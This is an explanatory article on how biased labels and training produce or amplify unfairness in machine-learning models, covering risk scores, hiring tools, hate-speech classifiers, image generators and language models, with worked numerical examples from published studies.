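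US judges often consult a risk score when they decide whether to detain an arrested person before trial. The score is supposed to estimate how likely the person is to commit another crime, but its developers can only train it on later arrests or convictions. The police do not detect every crime, and they detect more of them in some places than in others. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites a study of Seattle in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did the same. Another study, which measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones, found that the police issued more tickets in some neighbourhoods than in others for the same amount of speeding.

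Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that adding a feature to a model can worsen its predictions of the true label when the recorded label has systematic errors. For example, a feature that helps to predict arrests may make predictions of crime worse. Developers commonly give a model every feature they have because they assume that extra information can only help. This assumption is sound when the recorded label differs from the true one only by random noise.

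Suppose half the people in every neighbourhood commit one offence a year and the other half commit three. An offence leads to an arrest half the time in heavily policed areas and a tenth of the time in lightly policed ones. A model assesses people arrested at least once last year.

| People arrested last year | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Share who commit three offences a year | 64% | 73% |
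| Average offences next year | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Chance of an arrest next year | 74% | 22% |

Someone who offends only once a year is rarely caught in the lightly policed area, so an arrest there is stronger evidence of frequent offending. People with a record there therefore commit slightly more crime on average than people with a record in the heavily policed area. But they are much less likely to be arrested again, so a model that uses the neighbourhood gives them lower scores even though they offend more. This error can't occur in a model that uses only the arrest record.

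Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a general rule. Let *D* be the change in a person's prediction when the model also uses the extra feature, and let *Y* be the true outcome. If the model predicts the recorded label as well as its features allow, then

change in average squared error = average of *D*² − 2 × average of (*D* × *Y*).

Among people who are alike in their other features, *D* averages zero. The average of *D* × *Y* is therefore positive only if the feature tends to raise the predictions of people with higher true outcomes. If it tends to raise the predictions of people with lower true outcomes, the average is negative, and both parts of the formula add to the error. In the simplest case, a developer should leave out a feature if it is positively correlated with the recorded label and negatively correlated with the true outcome among people who are otherwise alike, or the reverse.

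A developer can calculate the first correlation from the data but usually has to make an assumption about the second. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this with 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody knows how many crimes these people went on to commit, the researchers simulated the crimes under a range of assumptions. The model without the neighbourhood was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, while the model with it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The experiment cannot show which assumption is true of the county.

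The evidence from medicine is firmer, because researchers there can observe something close to the true label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues re-examined the care programmes using a synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one on all 150 available features and the other on only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients. A hospital that has only cost labels might therefore do better by ignoring past costs.

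### Past decisions as the truth

An employer could use its past hiring decisions as labels, with 1 for everyone it hired and 0 for everyone it rejected. The model would then predict what the recruiters would have decided, and reproduce any prejudice they had against women.

The best-known example is a tool that Amazon began developing in 2014 to rate job applicants from one to five stars. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) describes it, based on interviews with five people familiar with the project. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and taught them to recognise about 50,000 terms from ten years of past résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool did not treat men and women alike when rating candidates for technical jobs. It marked down résumés with the word "women's", as in "women's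 chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found, but they could still have discriminated in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017, partly because of the sex bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

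Dastin does not state what label the models learned from. They may have learned from hiring decisions, and writers often cite the tool as proof that a model trained on biased decisions will reproduce them. That explanation is plausible, but the models may instead have learned from some other rating, or from how closely a résumé resembled those of past applicants. In the last case, the main fault would be in who had applied rather than in how Amazon had judged them.

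### Annotators and dialect

When no suitable record exists, developers pay people called annotators to label examples. Programs that detect abusive posts on social media learn from such labels. The annotators usually see only the text of a post, not who wrote it or for whom.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The more a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely annotators were to have called it offensive or abusive, with correlations of 0.42 in one collection and 0.35 in the other. Some of the words involved are insults in one community and ordinary speech in another. Perspective, a commercial tool trained on annotators' labels, gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him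 yesterday" a score of 6%.

Sap and colleagues then trained classifiers on the tweets. Among tweets that the annotators had not called offensive, the classifier trained on the smaller collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of those in African American English and 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. On tweets by people who had reported their own race, it was 1.5 times as likely to classify those by African Americans as offensive. The researchers assumed that tweets are equally toxic on average across dialects. Some of the gap would be justified if that were false.

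An experiment gives better evidence that the annotators were partly at fault. Sap and colleagues collected new labels for 1,351 tweets and divided the annotators into three groups. One saw only the text, one was also told the tweet's likely dialect, and one was asked to think about the author's likely race. The table shows how each group answered whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone.

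| What annotators had besides the text | No | Maybe | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% |
| The likely dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% |
| A prompt about the author's likely race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% |

The tweets were the same, so the difference must come from how people read them. But three quarters of the annotators were White, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) also warns that such information sometimes strengthens annotators' prejudices.

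Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same pattern in five collections of tweets in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. Classifiers trained on each collection tended to flag African American English as abusive at substantially higher rates. In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of the dialect that was responsible. When they replaced swear words with milder equivalents in about 6,000 tweets, classifiers flagged roughly 20% to 30% fewer of the tweets. Four grammatical features of the dialect made little difference.

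Labels also depend on whom a developer hires as annotators. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their beliefs. Those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57) and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. The same was true of more conservative annotators. A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, found similar but weaker effects for anti-Black posts.

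These results make it harder to say which label is fair. Someone either committed a crime or didn't, whatever the arrest record shows, but there may be no such fact about whether a post is offensive. Developers usually average a few annotators' answers or take a majority vote, which treats the typical annotator's view as correct. *Annotators with Attitudes* recommends recording who the annotators are and what they believe, so that users of the data can see whose judgement the labels reflect.

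### Why deleting the sensitive attribute often fails

An obvious response to biased labels is to delete the sensitive attribute so that a model cannot treat groups differently, and this sometimes works. In the relabelled applicant data, 75% of group A's high scorers and 45% of group B's have a positive label, so a model that uses the group as a feature rejects everyone in group B at a cut-off of 50%. If the test score is the only feature left, the model treats all 500 high scorers alike. Since 315 of them, or 63%, have a positive label, it accepts them all, which is the right decision on the fair labels.

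Real data contain many other features, and some of them reveal an applicant's group. Suppose that 80% of group B and 4% of group A live in one district, regardless of their score or suitability for the job. Then 93% of the applicants who live there belong to group B.

| High scorers | From group A | From group B | Recorded as suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the district | 12 | 160 | 81 of 172 = 47% |
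| Elsewhere | 288 | 40 | 234 of 328 = 71% |

A model that uses the score and the district rejects high scorers from the district and accepts the other high scorers. It accepts 96% of group A's high scorers and 20% of group B's, even though it isn't given anyone's group. It also rejects the 12 members of group A who live in the district.

The employer could delete the district as well, but a school, a hobby or the wording of a résumé might still reveal the group, as Amazon found. It is also not always clear which features to delete. In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out that even the number of a defendant's previous offences can reflect racial bias in policing. A court that removed every such feature might have nothing left to predict from.

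In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) tried to remove information about dialect instead of removing features. They used adversarial training, in which a second model is trained to predict a post's dialect from the classifier's internal representation of it, and the classifier is penalised when the prediction is correct. This substantially reduced false positives for African American English and hardly affected how well the classifier detected hate speech. But detection was measured against annotators' labels, so the true effect on accuracy could be better or worse.

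Deleting the group from the data also leaves the label unchanged. The health algorithm never used race, yet it underestimated Black patients' needs because it accurately predicted cost, which was its label. Deletion can also prevent a developer from making corrections that require knowing each person's group, such as setting separate cut-offs.

### How biased decisions can produce a lenient model

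All these examples support the common saying "bias in, bias out". But Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that under certain conditions, the more biased a decision-maker is against a group, the more favourably the trained model treats that group. They call this bias reversal.

Their main example is a police officer who decides which pedestrians to search for contraband, such as drugs or weapons. A model learns from the results of the searches to predict who is carrying some. The proof relies on three conditions:

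- The labels are selective, meaning that the data show whether a person had contraband only if the officer searched them.
- The officer is prejudiced in a particular way. He judges everyone's risk correctly but is willing to search Black pedestrians at a lower risk than White ones.
- The officer sees something relevant that is not in the data, such as how nervous a person looks.

In a hypothetical case, 300 Black pedestrians look identical in the records, but the officer can see that 100 are calm, 100 are nervous and 100 are behaving suspiciously. Their chances of carrying contraband are 10%, 30% and 50%, respectively. Without prejudice, he would search anyone whose risk is at least 45%. The more prejudiced he is, the further he lowers this threshold.

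| Officer's threshold | People searched | Contraband found | Share of searches that find contraband |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (no prejudice) | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 25% | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 5% | 300 | 90 | 30% |

A model trained on the searches has no data on behaviour, so it gives all 300 people the percentage in the last column. The unprejudiced officer searches only the most suspicious people, which makes the whole group look dangerous. The most prejudiced officer searches everybody, so the model learns the true rate of 30%. If the police then applied the original threshold of 45% to the model's percentages, they would search all 300 people with a model trained on the unprejudiced officer's data and none with a model trained on either of the other officers' data.

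The proof follows the same reasoning. If one lowers a threshold, the average of everything above it cannot rise. In Rambachan and Roth's notation, *Y* is 1 if a person carries contraband and *S* is 1 if the officer searches them. The model's prediction for Black pedestrians with a given record is

average of *Y* among those with *S* = 1 = μ + average of *U* among those with *U* ≥ *T*.

Here μ is the true rate for everyone with that record, *U* is how much the officer's additional information raises or lowers a person's risk, and *T* is the threshold *U* must reach for the officer to search that person. More prejudice lowers *T*, so the prediction falls or stays the same. The predictions for White pedestrians do not change, because the officer's threshold for them stays the same.

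The result also holds when prejudice leads to fewer labels. A manager who dislikes group B may hire only its most impressive candidates, judging them partly by unrecorded interviews. If a model is trained on the later job performance of the people hired, its examples from group B are unusually good employees, so it overestimates the group's other applicants. Rambachan and Roth note that the model's predictions become less accurate as the manager's prejudice increases, but the errors favour group B.

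They tested the theory on New York's stop-and-frisk programme, using records of more than 4 million stops and over 350,000 searches from 2008 to 2013. They kept the searches of Black and non-Hispanic White people, for which the outcome was known. They withheld the officer's stated reason for a stop, such as a suspicious object, from the final model. Using half of these searches, they first trained a model on all the information, including that reason, to estimate each person's risk. In the other half, they deleted the search results for people whose estimated risk was below a chosen threshold, as though the police had never searched them. They lowered the threshold for Black people and raised it for White people to increase the Black share of the remaining searches from 80% to 95%, while always keeping half of the total.

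Rambachan and Roth then trained new models without the stated reasons. As the simulated prejudice increased, fewer Black people were in the top half of predicted risk, which matches the theory. The effect can therefore occur with realistic features and limited data. But the experiment does not show that the real police data had made any model lenient, because they added the prejudice themselves and could use only data on people whom officers had searched.

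Either of two changes to the label brings back the ordinary result. One is to predict *S*, the decision to search, for everyone the officer saw. The other is to predict *S* × *Y*, which counts a person as positive only if the officer searched them and found something, so everyone he did not search counts as innocent. The table shows the three labels applied to the same 300 people.

| Officer's threshold | *Y*, searched people only | *S*, everyone | *S* × *Y*, everyone |
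|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (no prejudice) | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 25% | 40% | 67% | 27% |
| 5% | 30% | 100% | 30% |

The first row also gives the predictions for White pedestrians who behave in the same way. Compared with that row, prejudice lowers the predictions for Black pedestrians when the label is *Y* and raises them when the label is *S* or *S* × *Y*. When a model learns *Y* from searched people, prejudice affects only who is in the data. When it learns *S* or *S* × *Y* from everyone, nobody is missing from the data, but prejudice affects the labels.

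Deleting race from the features may not prevent bias reversal. If the other features reveal race completely, the model makes the same predictions as before, so the proxy preserves the leniency towards Black pedestrians. If they reveal it only partly, Rambachan and Roth show that the gap between the groups can increase or decrease.

The model is lenient only compared with one trained on an unprejudiced officer's data, and Rambachan and Roth do not claim that it is fair. In the example, the leniency also means searching 210 people who carried nothing, compared with 50 if the officer had not been prejudiced. The proof assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct, so it would not apply if officers planted evidence or ignored what they found on White people. It also would not apply directly to a manager who wrote unfair performance reviews of the people he hired. It holds if officers make a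 certain kind of random error, but it may not if their prejudice is a false stereotype about who carries contraband.

Many real systems use one of the labels that pass the prejudice on. According to Rambachan and Roth, developers of hiring algorithms commonly use the human decision as the label. In medicine, developers often count untested patients as healthy, which is the *S* × *Y* label. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) gives the example of heart disease, for which doctors test women too rarely. A model that treats untested women as healthy underestimates women's risk and may recommend even fewer tests for them. Developers could train the model on tested patients alone, but this may discard much of the data, and the model may not work for the kinds of patients doctors seldom test. If doctors choose whom to test partly by signs that nobody records,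 the tested patients will also be sicker than untested patients with the same records, just as the people the officer searched were more likely to carry contraband.

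## How training enlarges a bias in the data

Rambachan and Roth's result shows that a model can treat a group more leniently than the prejudice behind its data would suggest. But training can also enlarge a disparity, so that the link between group and label is stronger in the model's outputs than in its training data. Researchers call this bias amplification.

In the employer's records, 50% of group A and 30% of group B have a positive label. A model that accepts 50% of A and 30% of B reproduces the bias, one that accepts 55% and 25% amplifies it, and one that accepts 45% and 35% dampens it. Amplification is measured against the training distribution P_D, not the fair distribution P, so a model can be unfair without amplifying the bias. If half of each group is in fact suitable, the model that accepts 50% and 30% is as unfair as the manager's ratings, but its amplification is zero.

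Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, compared the COMPAS risk scores of criminal defendants from two racial groups. They found that amplification was close to zero at almost every cut-off, but the groups' false positive rates differed widely at all realistic ones.

### How ranking widens a gap

Suppose a model is trained on the records in which 80 suitable members of group B are labelled unsuitable, and the features reveal an applicant's group but nothing else about the label. The best prediction it can make is a 50% chance of being labelled suitable for everyone in group A and a 30% chance for everyone in group B, which reproduces the bias in the records without yet enlarging it.

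Now the employer fills 300 places with the highest-ranked applicants. All 600 members of group A rank above all 400 members of group B, so group A gets every place. The acceptance rates are 50% for group A and 0% for group B, and the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 50.

A lottery would avoid this. If the employer accepted each applicant with the predicted probability, it would take on about 300 people from group A and 120 from group B, and the gap would stay at 20 points. If it had only 300 places and reduced every applicant's chance by the same factor, about 214 places would go to group A and 86 to group B.

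The ranking does better than the lottery only on the recorded labels. About 150 of the 300 people it selects have a positive label in the records, compared with 133 of those the lottery selects. On the fair labels, both methods select about 150 suitable people.

More informative features can reduce amplification. Suppose the model also uses the test score from the earlier example, and the employer has 420 places, one for each positive label. Group A's 300 high scorers fill the first 300 places because their predicted probability is 75%, compared with 45% for group B's 200 high scorers. Group B gets the remaining 120 places, and the gap returns to 20 points.

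| How the employer chooses | Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the recorded labels | 300 (50%) | 120 (30%) | 20 points |
| Lottery with the predicted probabilities | 300 (50%) | 120 (30%) | 20 points |
| Top 300, ranked by group alone | 300 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 50 points |
| Top 420, ranked by group alone | 420 (70%) | 0 (0%) | 70 points |
| Top 300, ranked by group and score | 300 (50%) | 0 (0%) | 50 points |
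| Top 420, ranked by group and score | 300 (50%) | 120 (30%) | 20 points |

The score makes no difference when there are only 300 places, because group A's high scorers fill them all. Amplification therefore depends on both the model and how the employer turns its predictions into decisions. If the model predicted every recorded label correctly and the employer accepted exactly the people with a positive label, the bias could not be amplified.

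### Men, women and cooking

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) reported the first measurement of bias amplification, which was in image recognition. The study used about 60,000 photographs of people engaged in 212 activities, and its model had to name the activity and the person doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training images of cooking, but in 16% of the model's predictions for new images.

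Zhao and colleagues identified the sex that was more common in each activity in the training data, then calculated how much its share rose in the predictions. The average rise was 5.0 percentage points overall and 7.2 points for activities in which one sex made up more than 70% of the people. Men's share of the people serving fell from 40% to 12%, and their share of those tuning something rose from 88% to 100%. Only 46% of the activities showed amplification.

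The reason is similar to the one in the ranking example. If a picture of someone cooking gives no clue to the person's sex, always guessing "woman" is right 67% of the time, while guessing "woman" for a random 67% of the pictures and "man" for the rest is right only 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). A model trained for accuracy therefore chooses the majority answer whenever the picture leaves the answer unclear.

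Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct the predictions by adding a constraint intended to keep each activity's ratio of men to women within five points of the ratio in the training data. This reduced average amplification by 40.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, but men's share of the predicted cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. Removing the amplification completely would have raised their share only to 33%, the figure in the training data.

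### A measure with a direction

Wang and Russakovsky found three faults in this way of measuring amplification. One is that it can give very different scores to models that amplify equally. Suppose 40 of 50 people in one group and 10 of 50 in another have a positive label. A model that wrongly rejects the second group's ten positive people scores 0.20, while one that wrongly accepts the first group's ten negative people scores only 0.03.

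The measure also doesn't account for how common each group is. In COCO, another image collection that Zhao and colleagues used, about 70% of the people are men. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with an oven, so the measure counts ovens as linked to men. But 56% is less than men's share of the collection, so ovens are actually linked to women. When the model strengthened the link to women, the measure recorded a reduction in bias.

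Finally, the measure does not show which prediction went wrong. Men's share of the people pictured with a keyboard rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. The model might have predicted a keyboard because it detected a man, or predicted a man because it detected a keyboard. Wang and Russakovsky measured the two separately and found that the model predicted too few keyboards in pictures of men but too many men in pictures with keyboards, so the fault was in how it predicted people's sex.

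Their own measure, in a slightly simplified notation, is

amplification = (1 / *mn*) × sum of *s* × Δ.

Here *m* is the number of groups, *n* is the number of labels the model predicts, and the sum covers every pair of a group and a label. Δ is the share of the group to which the model gives the label, minus the share that has the label in the data:

Δ = P(predicted label | group) − P(recorded label | group).

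The sign *s* is +1 if the group and the label occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and −1 otherwise. An increase therefore counts as amplification if the group and the label already occur together unusually often in the data, and a decrease counts as amplification if they occur together unusually rarely.

When the employer fills 300 places by rank, group A's acceptance rate equals its recorded rate, so Δ is 0. For group B, Δ is 0% − 30%, or −30 points, and *s* is −1, so their product is +30 points. Dividing by the number of groups times the number of labels (2 × 1) gives 15 points. With two groups and one yes-or-no label, this measure is always half the growth in the gap.

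The formula measures the influence of group on the predicted label. Swapping the two in Δ gives the influence of the label on the predicted group. Wang and Russakovsky showed why the two influences should be measured separately by covering the people in COCO's images. On Zhao and colleagues' measure, amplification rose from 0.010 to 0.019 as the people were covered, although the images then revealed less about their sex. Measured separately, the influence of sex on the predicted objects fell from 0.001 to −0.005, while the influence of objects on the predicted sex rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the model now had to predict people's sex from the objects around them. This second kind of amplification can occur only in systems that predict people's sex.

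Small technical choices can greatly change the results. The model for COCO predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images, although men appeared in 71.2%. When Wang and Russakovsky adjusted its cut-off so that the predicted share matched the real one, amplification on the original measure fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' constraint had reduced it only to 0.021.

Two models trained in the same way from different random starting points can be equally accurate but amplify bias by different amounts. Wang and Russakovsky therefore recommend training several models and reporting the range of results. In their survey of 48 fairness papers from major conferences, 25 reported a fairness measure without error bars.

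### When models amplify most

Photographs of men and women differ in many ways, which makes it hard to tell what causes amplification. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, avoided this problem by creating artificial groups. They took standard collections of small images, such as pictures of clothing, and randomly labeled half the categories positive and half negative. They then inverted some images, as in a photographic negative, and treated the inverted and ordinary images as two groups.

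Hall and colleagues inverted each positive image with probability ½ − ε and each negative image with probability ½ + ε, so ε set the strength of the bias. At ε = 0, inversion is unrelated to the label, and at ε = ½, it determines the label. At ε = 0.3, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones. With equal numbers of positive and negative images, 80% of the ordinary images and 20% of the inverted ones are then positive, a gap of 60 percentage points.

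They used Wang and Russakovsky's measure and averaged the results of many models. The models did not amplify bias at ε = 0, when the data had none, or with the clothing images at ε = ½, when the bias was already at its maximum. Between these extremes the models consistently amplified the bias, usually by more when the data were more biased.

**Model capacity.** Hall and colleagues varied the number of layers in the network, the number of channels per layer, and the penalty that training puts on large weights. Amplification was lowest at a medium capacity and higher on either side. They suggest that a small model relies on inversion because inversion is easy to detect, while a large model can detect both the object and the inversion, and uses the inversion to make its predictions more confident. The penalty that minimised amplification was almost three times as large as the one that maximised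 accuracy, so developers may sometimes have to choose between low amplification and high accuracy.

**Training set size.** Accuracy improved steadily as the researchers increased the training set from a tenth of the available images to all of them, but amplification was highest at intermediate sizes. A model trained on very little data may fit chance patterns in its sample instead of learning the real link between group and label, so it can't amplify that link. A model with plenty of data can represent the true pattern more accurately.

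At ε = 0.3, amplification was strongest early in training. The model soon became accurate on images that had the majority label for their group, but it misclassified most of the others. As training continued, it relied more on the objects themselves and amplification declined, though it rose slightly again towards the end. A developer who stops training early to save money could therefore end up with a more biased model.

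Hall and colleagues suspected that the model amplified the bias early in training because inversion is easier to recognise than the objects in the images. To test this, they swapped the roles, so that the model predicted whether an image was inverted and the objects defined the groups. This time, the model dampened the bias early in training.

In a further experiment they blended two pictures into one, using the formula

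blended image = η × group picture + (1 − η) × label picture.

The label picture determined the correct answer, and the group picture determined the group. When η was low, the group was hard to see and the models dampened the bias. Once η passed one half, the group became easier to see than the label, and amplification grew and eventually became positive. So amplification seems to occur mainly when a model can recognise the group more easily than the label.

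Many decisions about people fit this description. An applicant's first name often reveals their sex immediately, while their suitability for a job is hard to judge from a résumé. But the experiments used only images, two groups and yes-or-no labels, so they can't show how large the effect would be in hiring.

### What a simple mathematical model predicts

Experiments cover only the settings that researchers happen to try. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, instead derived formulas for ridge regression, a method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of the features. It chooses the weights that minimise

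average squared error + λ × sum of the squared weights.

The second term is a form of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. A larger λ keeps the weights smaller. Subramonian and colleagues imitated neural networks of different sizes by first passing the features through a random transformation with an adjustable number of outputs.

They use "bias amplification" in a different sense, for a gap in errors rather than a gap in predicted labels. Let *f* be one model trained on both groups, *f*₁ and *f*₂ separate models for groups 1 and 2, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ the expected squared errors for each group. Their measure is

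|*R*₂(*f*) − *R*₁(*f*)| ÷ |*R*₂(*f*₂) − *R*₁(*f*₁)|.

For instance, if the separate models have errors of 10 and 12 and the joint model has errors of 9 and 14, the gap grows from 2 to 5, a ratio of 2.5. A ratio above 1 means training on both groups together widened the gap.

The theory predicts that this can happen even when the groups are the same size and the data contain no misleading correlations, so balancing the groups may not prevent it. Simulations closely matched the formulas.

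The effect of regularisation depends on the size of the model. When λ is very large, the ratio is close to 1 for models of every size. As λ shrinks, models with more parameters than training examples usually amplify the gap more, until the amplification levels off. Models with fewer parameters than examples usually narrow the gap, and models with about as many parameters as examples first narrow it and then widen it. An intermediate λ may therefore be best, and developers can look for one by measuring both the overall error and the gap on held-out data.

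In simple cases, training for longer has the same effect as reducing λ, so the theory implies that amplification in large models grows during training. Hall and colleagues instead found that it was strongest at the start. The results are compatible because the group was an easy clue to the label in Hall and colleagues' images, and the model used that clue first, then relied on it less as it learned to recognise the objects. The simulations contained no such clue.

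Making a model larger does not always remove the gap in error between groups. Subramonian and colleagues studied data in which some features vary only in the minority group and are irrelevant to the label. As the number of parameters increased, the minority's error could rise steeply before it fell again. In some settings it then levelled off above the majority's error. The gap was smaller when more of the features were relevant.

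Joint training can also help the disadvantaged group. Subramonian and colleagues coloured images of handwritten digits red or green at random, then mislabelled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. When they trained a separate model for each colour, the models differed widely in their errors because the green model learned from much worse labels. A joint model had similar errors for both colours, since the rule for recognising a digit does not depend on its colour and the cleaner red labels helped with the green digits.

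The theory covers linear models and features with roughly bell-shaped distributions. The digit experiment used an ordinary neural network and still matched the prediction, but Subramonian and colleagues acknowledge that amplification may work differently in nonlinear networks.

### Image generators and their captions

Whether an image generator amplifies bias depends on the baseline, as with the pictures of chief executives. Wang and Russakovsky illustrated this with a language model that filled in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations. The same outputs had an amplification of 0.14 relative to equal use of "he" and "she", 0.04 relative to Wikipedia, which was part of the model's training data, and −0.13 relative to the US workforce.

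Many studies of image generators use the workforce as their baseline. For *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026), Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 pictures of 20 occupations with four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Women's share of the pictures averaged 20 to 31 percentage points below their share of the US workforce, depending on the version. Women make up 48% of scientists but only 1% to 18% of the scientists in the pictures. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) compared pictures of hundreds of occupations with workforce figures and found that where most workers are men, generators almost always exaggerated that majority.

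These findings show that the pictures misrepresent the workforce, but not that training enlarged a bias in the data, because the training pictures may already have contained too few women. Testing whether training enlarged the bias requires a comparison with the training pictures.

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, made this comparison for Stable Diffusion, whose training data are public. For each of 62 occupations, they sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation and generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They measured how far women's share was from 50% in each set and subtracted the training figure from the generated one. On average, women's share was 12.57 percentage points further from 50% in the generated pictures than in the training pictures,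 which looks like strong amplification.

But almost 60% of the captions revealed the person's sex, while none of the prompts did. People also tend to mention a person's sex when it is unexpected. For example, captions stated the sex of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training pictures of mechanics show women, and the captions state the person's sex for 68 of the women and 270 of the 900 men. Women make up 32 of the other 662 pictures, or 5%. A model that has learned this pattern perfectly will draw women 5% of the time when a prompt doesn't mention sex. It seems to have halved women's share, which is 10% across all the training pictures, but it has only reproduced their share of the pictures whose captions don't mention sex either.

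Seshadri and colleagues tested the explanation by making the captions and prompts more alike.

| Training pictures and prompts compared | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without words for a person's sex | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
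| The same, only captions without words for a person's sex | 2.05 |

Similarity mattered because training captions often describe something different from what the prompt produces. Some captions with the word "president" described the heads of companies and local associations, but the generator usually drew a national leader.

The last two rows come closest to a fair comparison, and in them the model mostly reproduces its data. Some amplification remains, and even the 0.68 points are statistically distinguishable from zero. With both restrictions in place, the prompt "A portrait photo of" still had an average amplification of 8.72 points. The differences between captions and prompts that Seshadri and colleagues tested do not explain this remaining amplification.

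The result changes what explains the bias more than it changes the harm, because most users type short prompts that do not mention sex and so see few female mechanics whatever the cause. But if the cause is the wording of the captions, developers could rewrite them to resemble real requests, which Seshadri and colleagues suggest as one possible remedy.

### Language models and their pretraining data

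Developers of language models rarely publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI has done so for its OLMo models. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) compared the first 7-billion-parameter OLMo model with Dolma, the text it was trained on. They counted how often words for men and women appeared in the same sentence as each of 220 occupations. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with words for women, and most had a lower share of women in the text than in the US workforce.

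They then had the model complete neutral openings such as "On a typical day, the [occupation]", and the completions underrepresented women slightly more than the training data did. Versions trained further to follow instructions showed less of this bias but kept the stereotypes about which jobs belong to which sex.

The text and the prompts here may differ in the same way that Seshadri and colleagues' captions and prompts do. If writers mention a mechanic's sex more often when she is a woman, counting every sentence with a gendered word overstates women's share of mechanics. Some of the small amplification could therefore come from the comparison rather than the training.

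In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 copies of language models saved at different points in training. They measured how often each copy gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one that calls Italians lazy, than to the same sentence with the opposite trait. In a small OLMo 2 model, most of the preference for stereotypes developed in the first 7% of pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, and the preference changed little afterwards.

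Yahia and colleagues also checked which word pairs occur together unusually often in the pretraining text. The more strongly a stereotyped pair was associated in the text, the more the model tended to prefer the stereotyped sentence. This supports the view that models learn stereotypes along with other patterns of language, but it doesn't show whether they merely reproduce the stereotypes or amplify them. A model that doubled the strength of every association would show the same correlation as one that copied them exactly.

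Their results also support Wang and Russakovsky's warning about chance. On one test, ten copies of one model that differed only in their random starting points had overall scores within four percentage points of each other, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points.

Later stages of training can move a model away from its data in an unexpected direction. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, asked a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to write about people in 15 occupations without stating their sex. After pretraining, the developers had trained the model in three stages, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally on tasks with checkable solutions. Compared with the pretrained model, the odds that the model made the person a woman were 2.31 times as high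 after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If half the characters had been women before these stages, their share would have risen to 70%, 73% and 76%.

The example answers do not explain the rise. They used words for women only 7.7% more often than words for men, and most of their mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. Gadhia and colleagues did not examine the preference data in the same way, so the cause of the later increases is unknown. The order of the occupations stayed stereotyped, with secretaries and nurses most likely to be women and carpenters least likely. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) describes a similar pattern in ten language models. In the models' stories, women made up at least 80% of the characters in 35 of 106 occupations, while men did so in only five.

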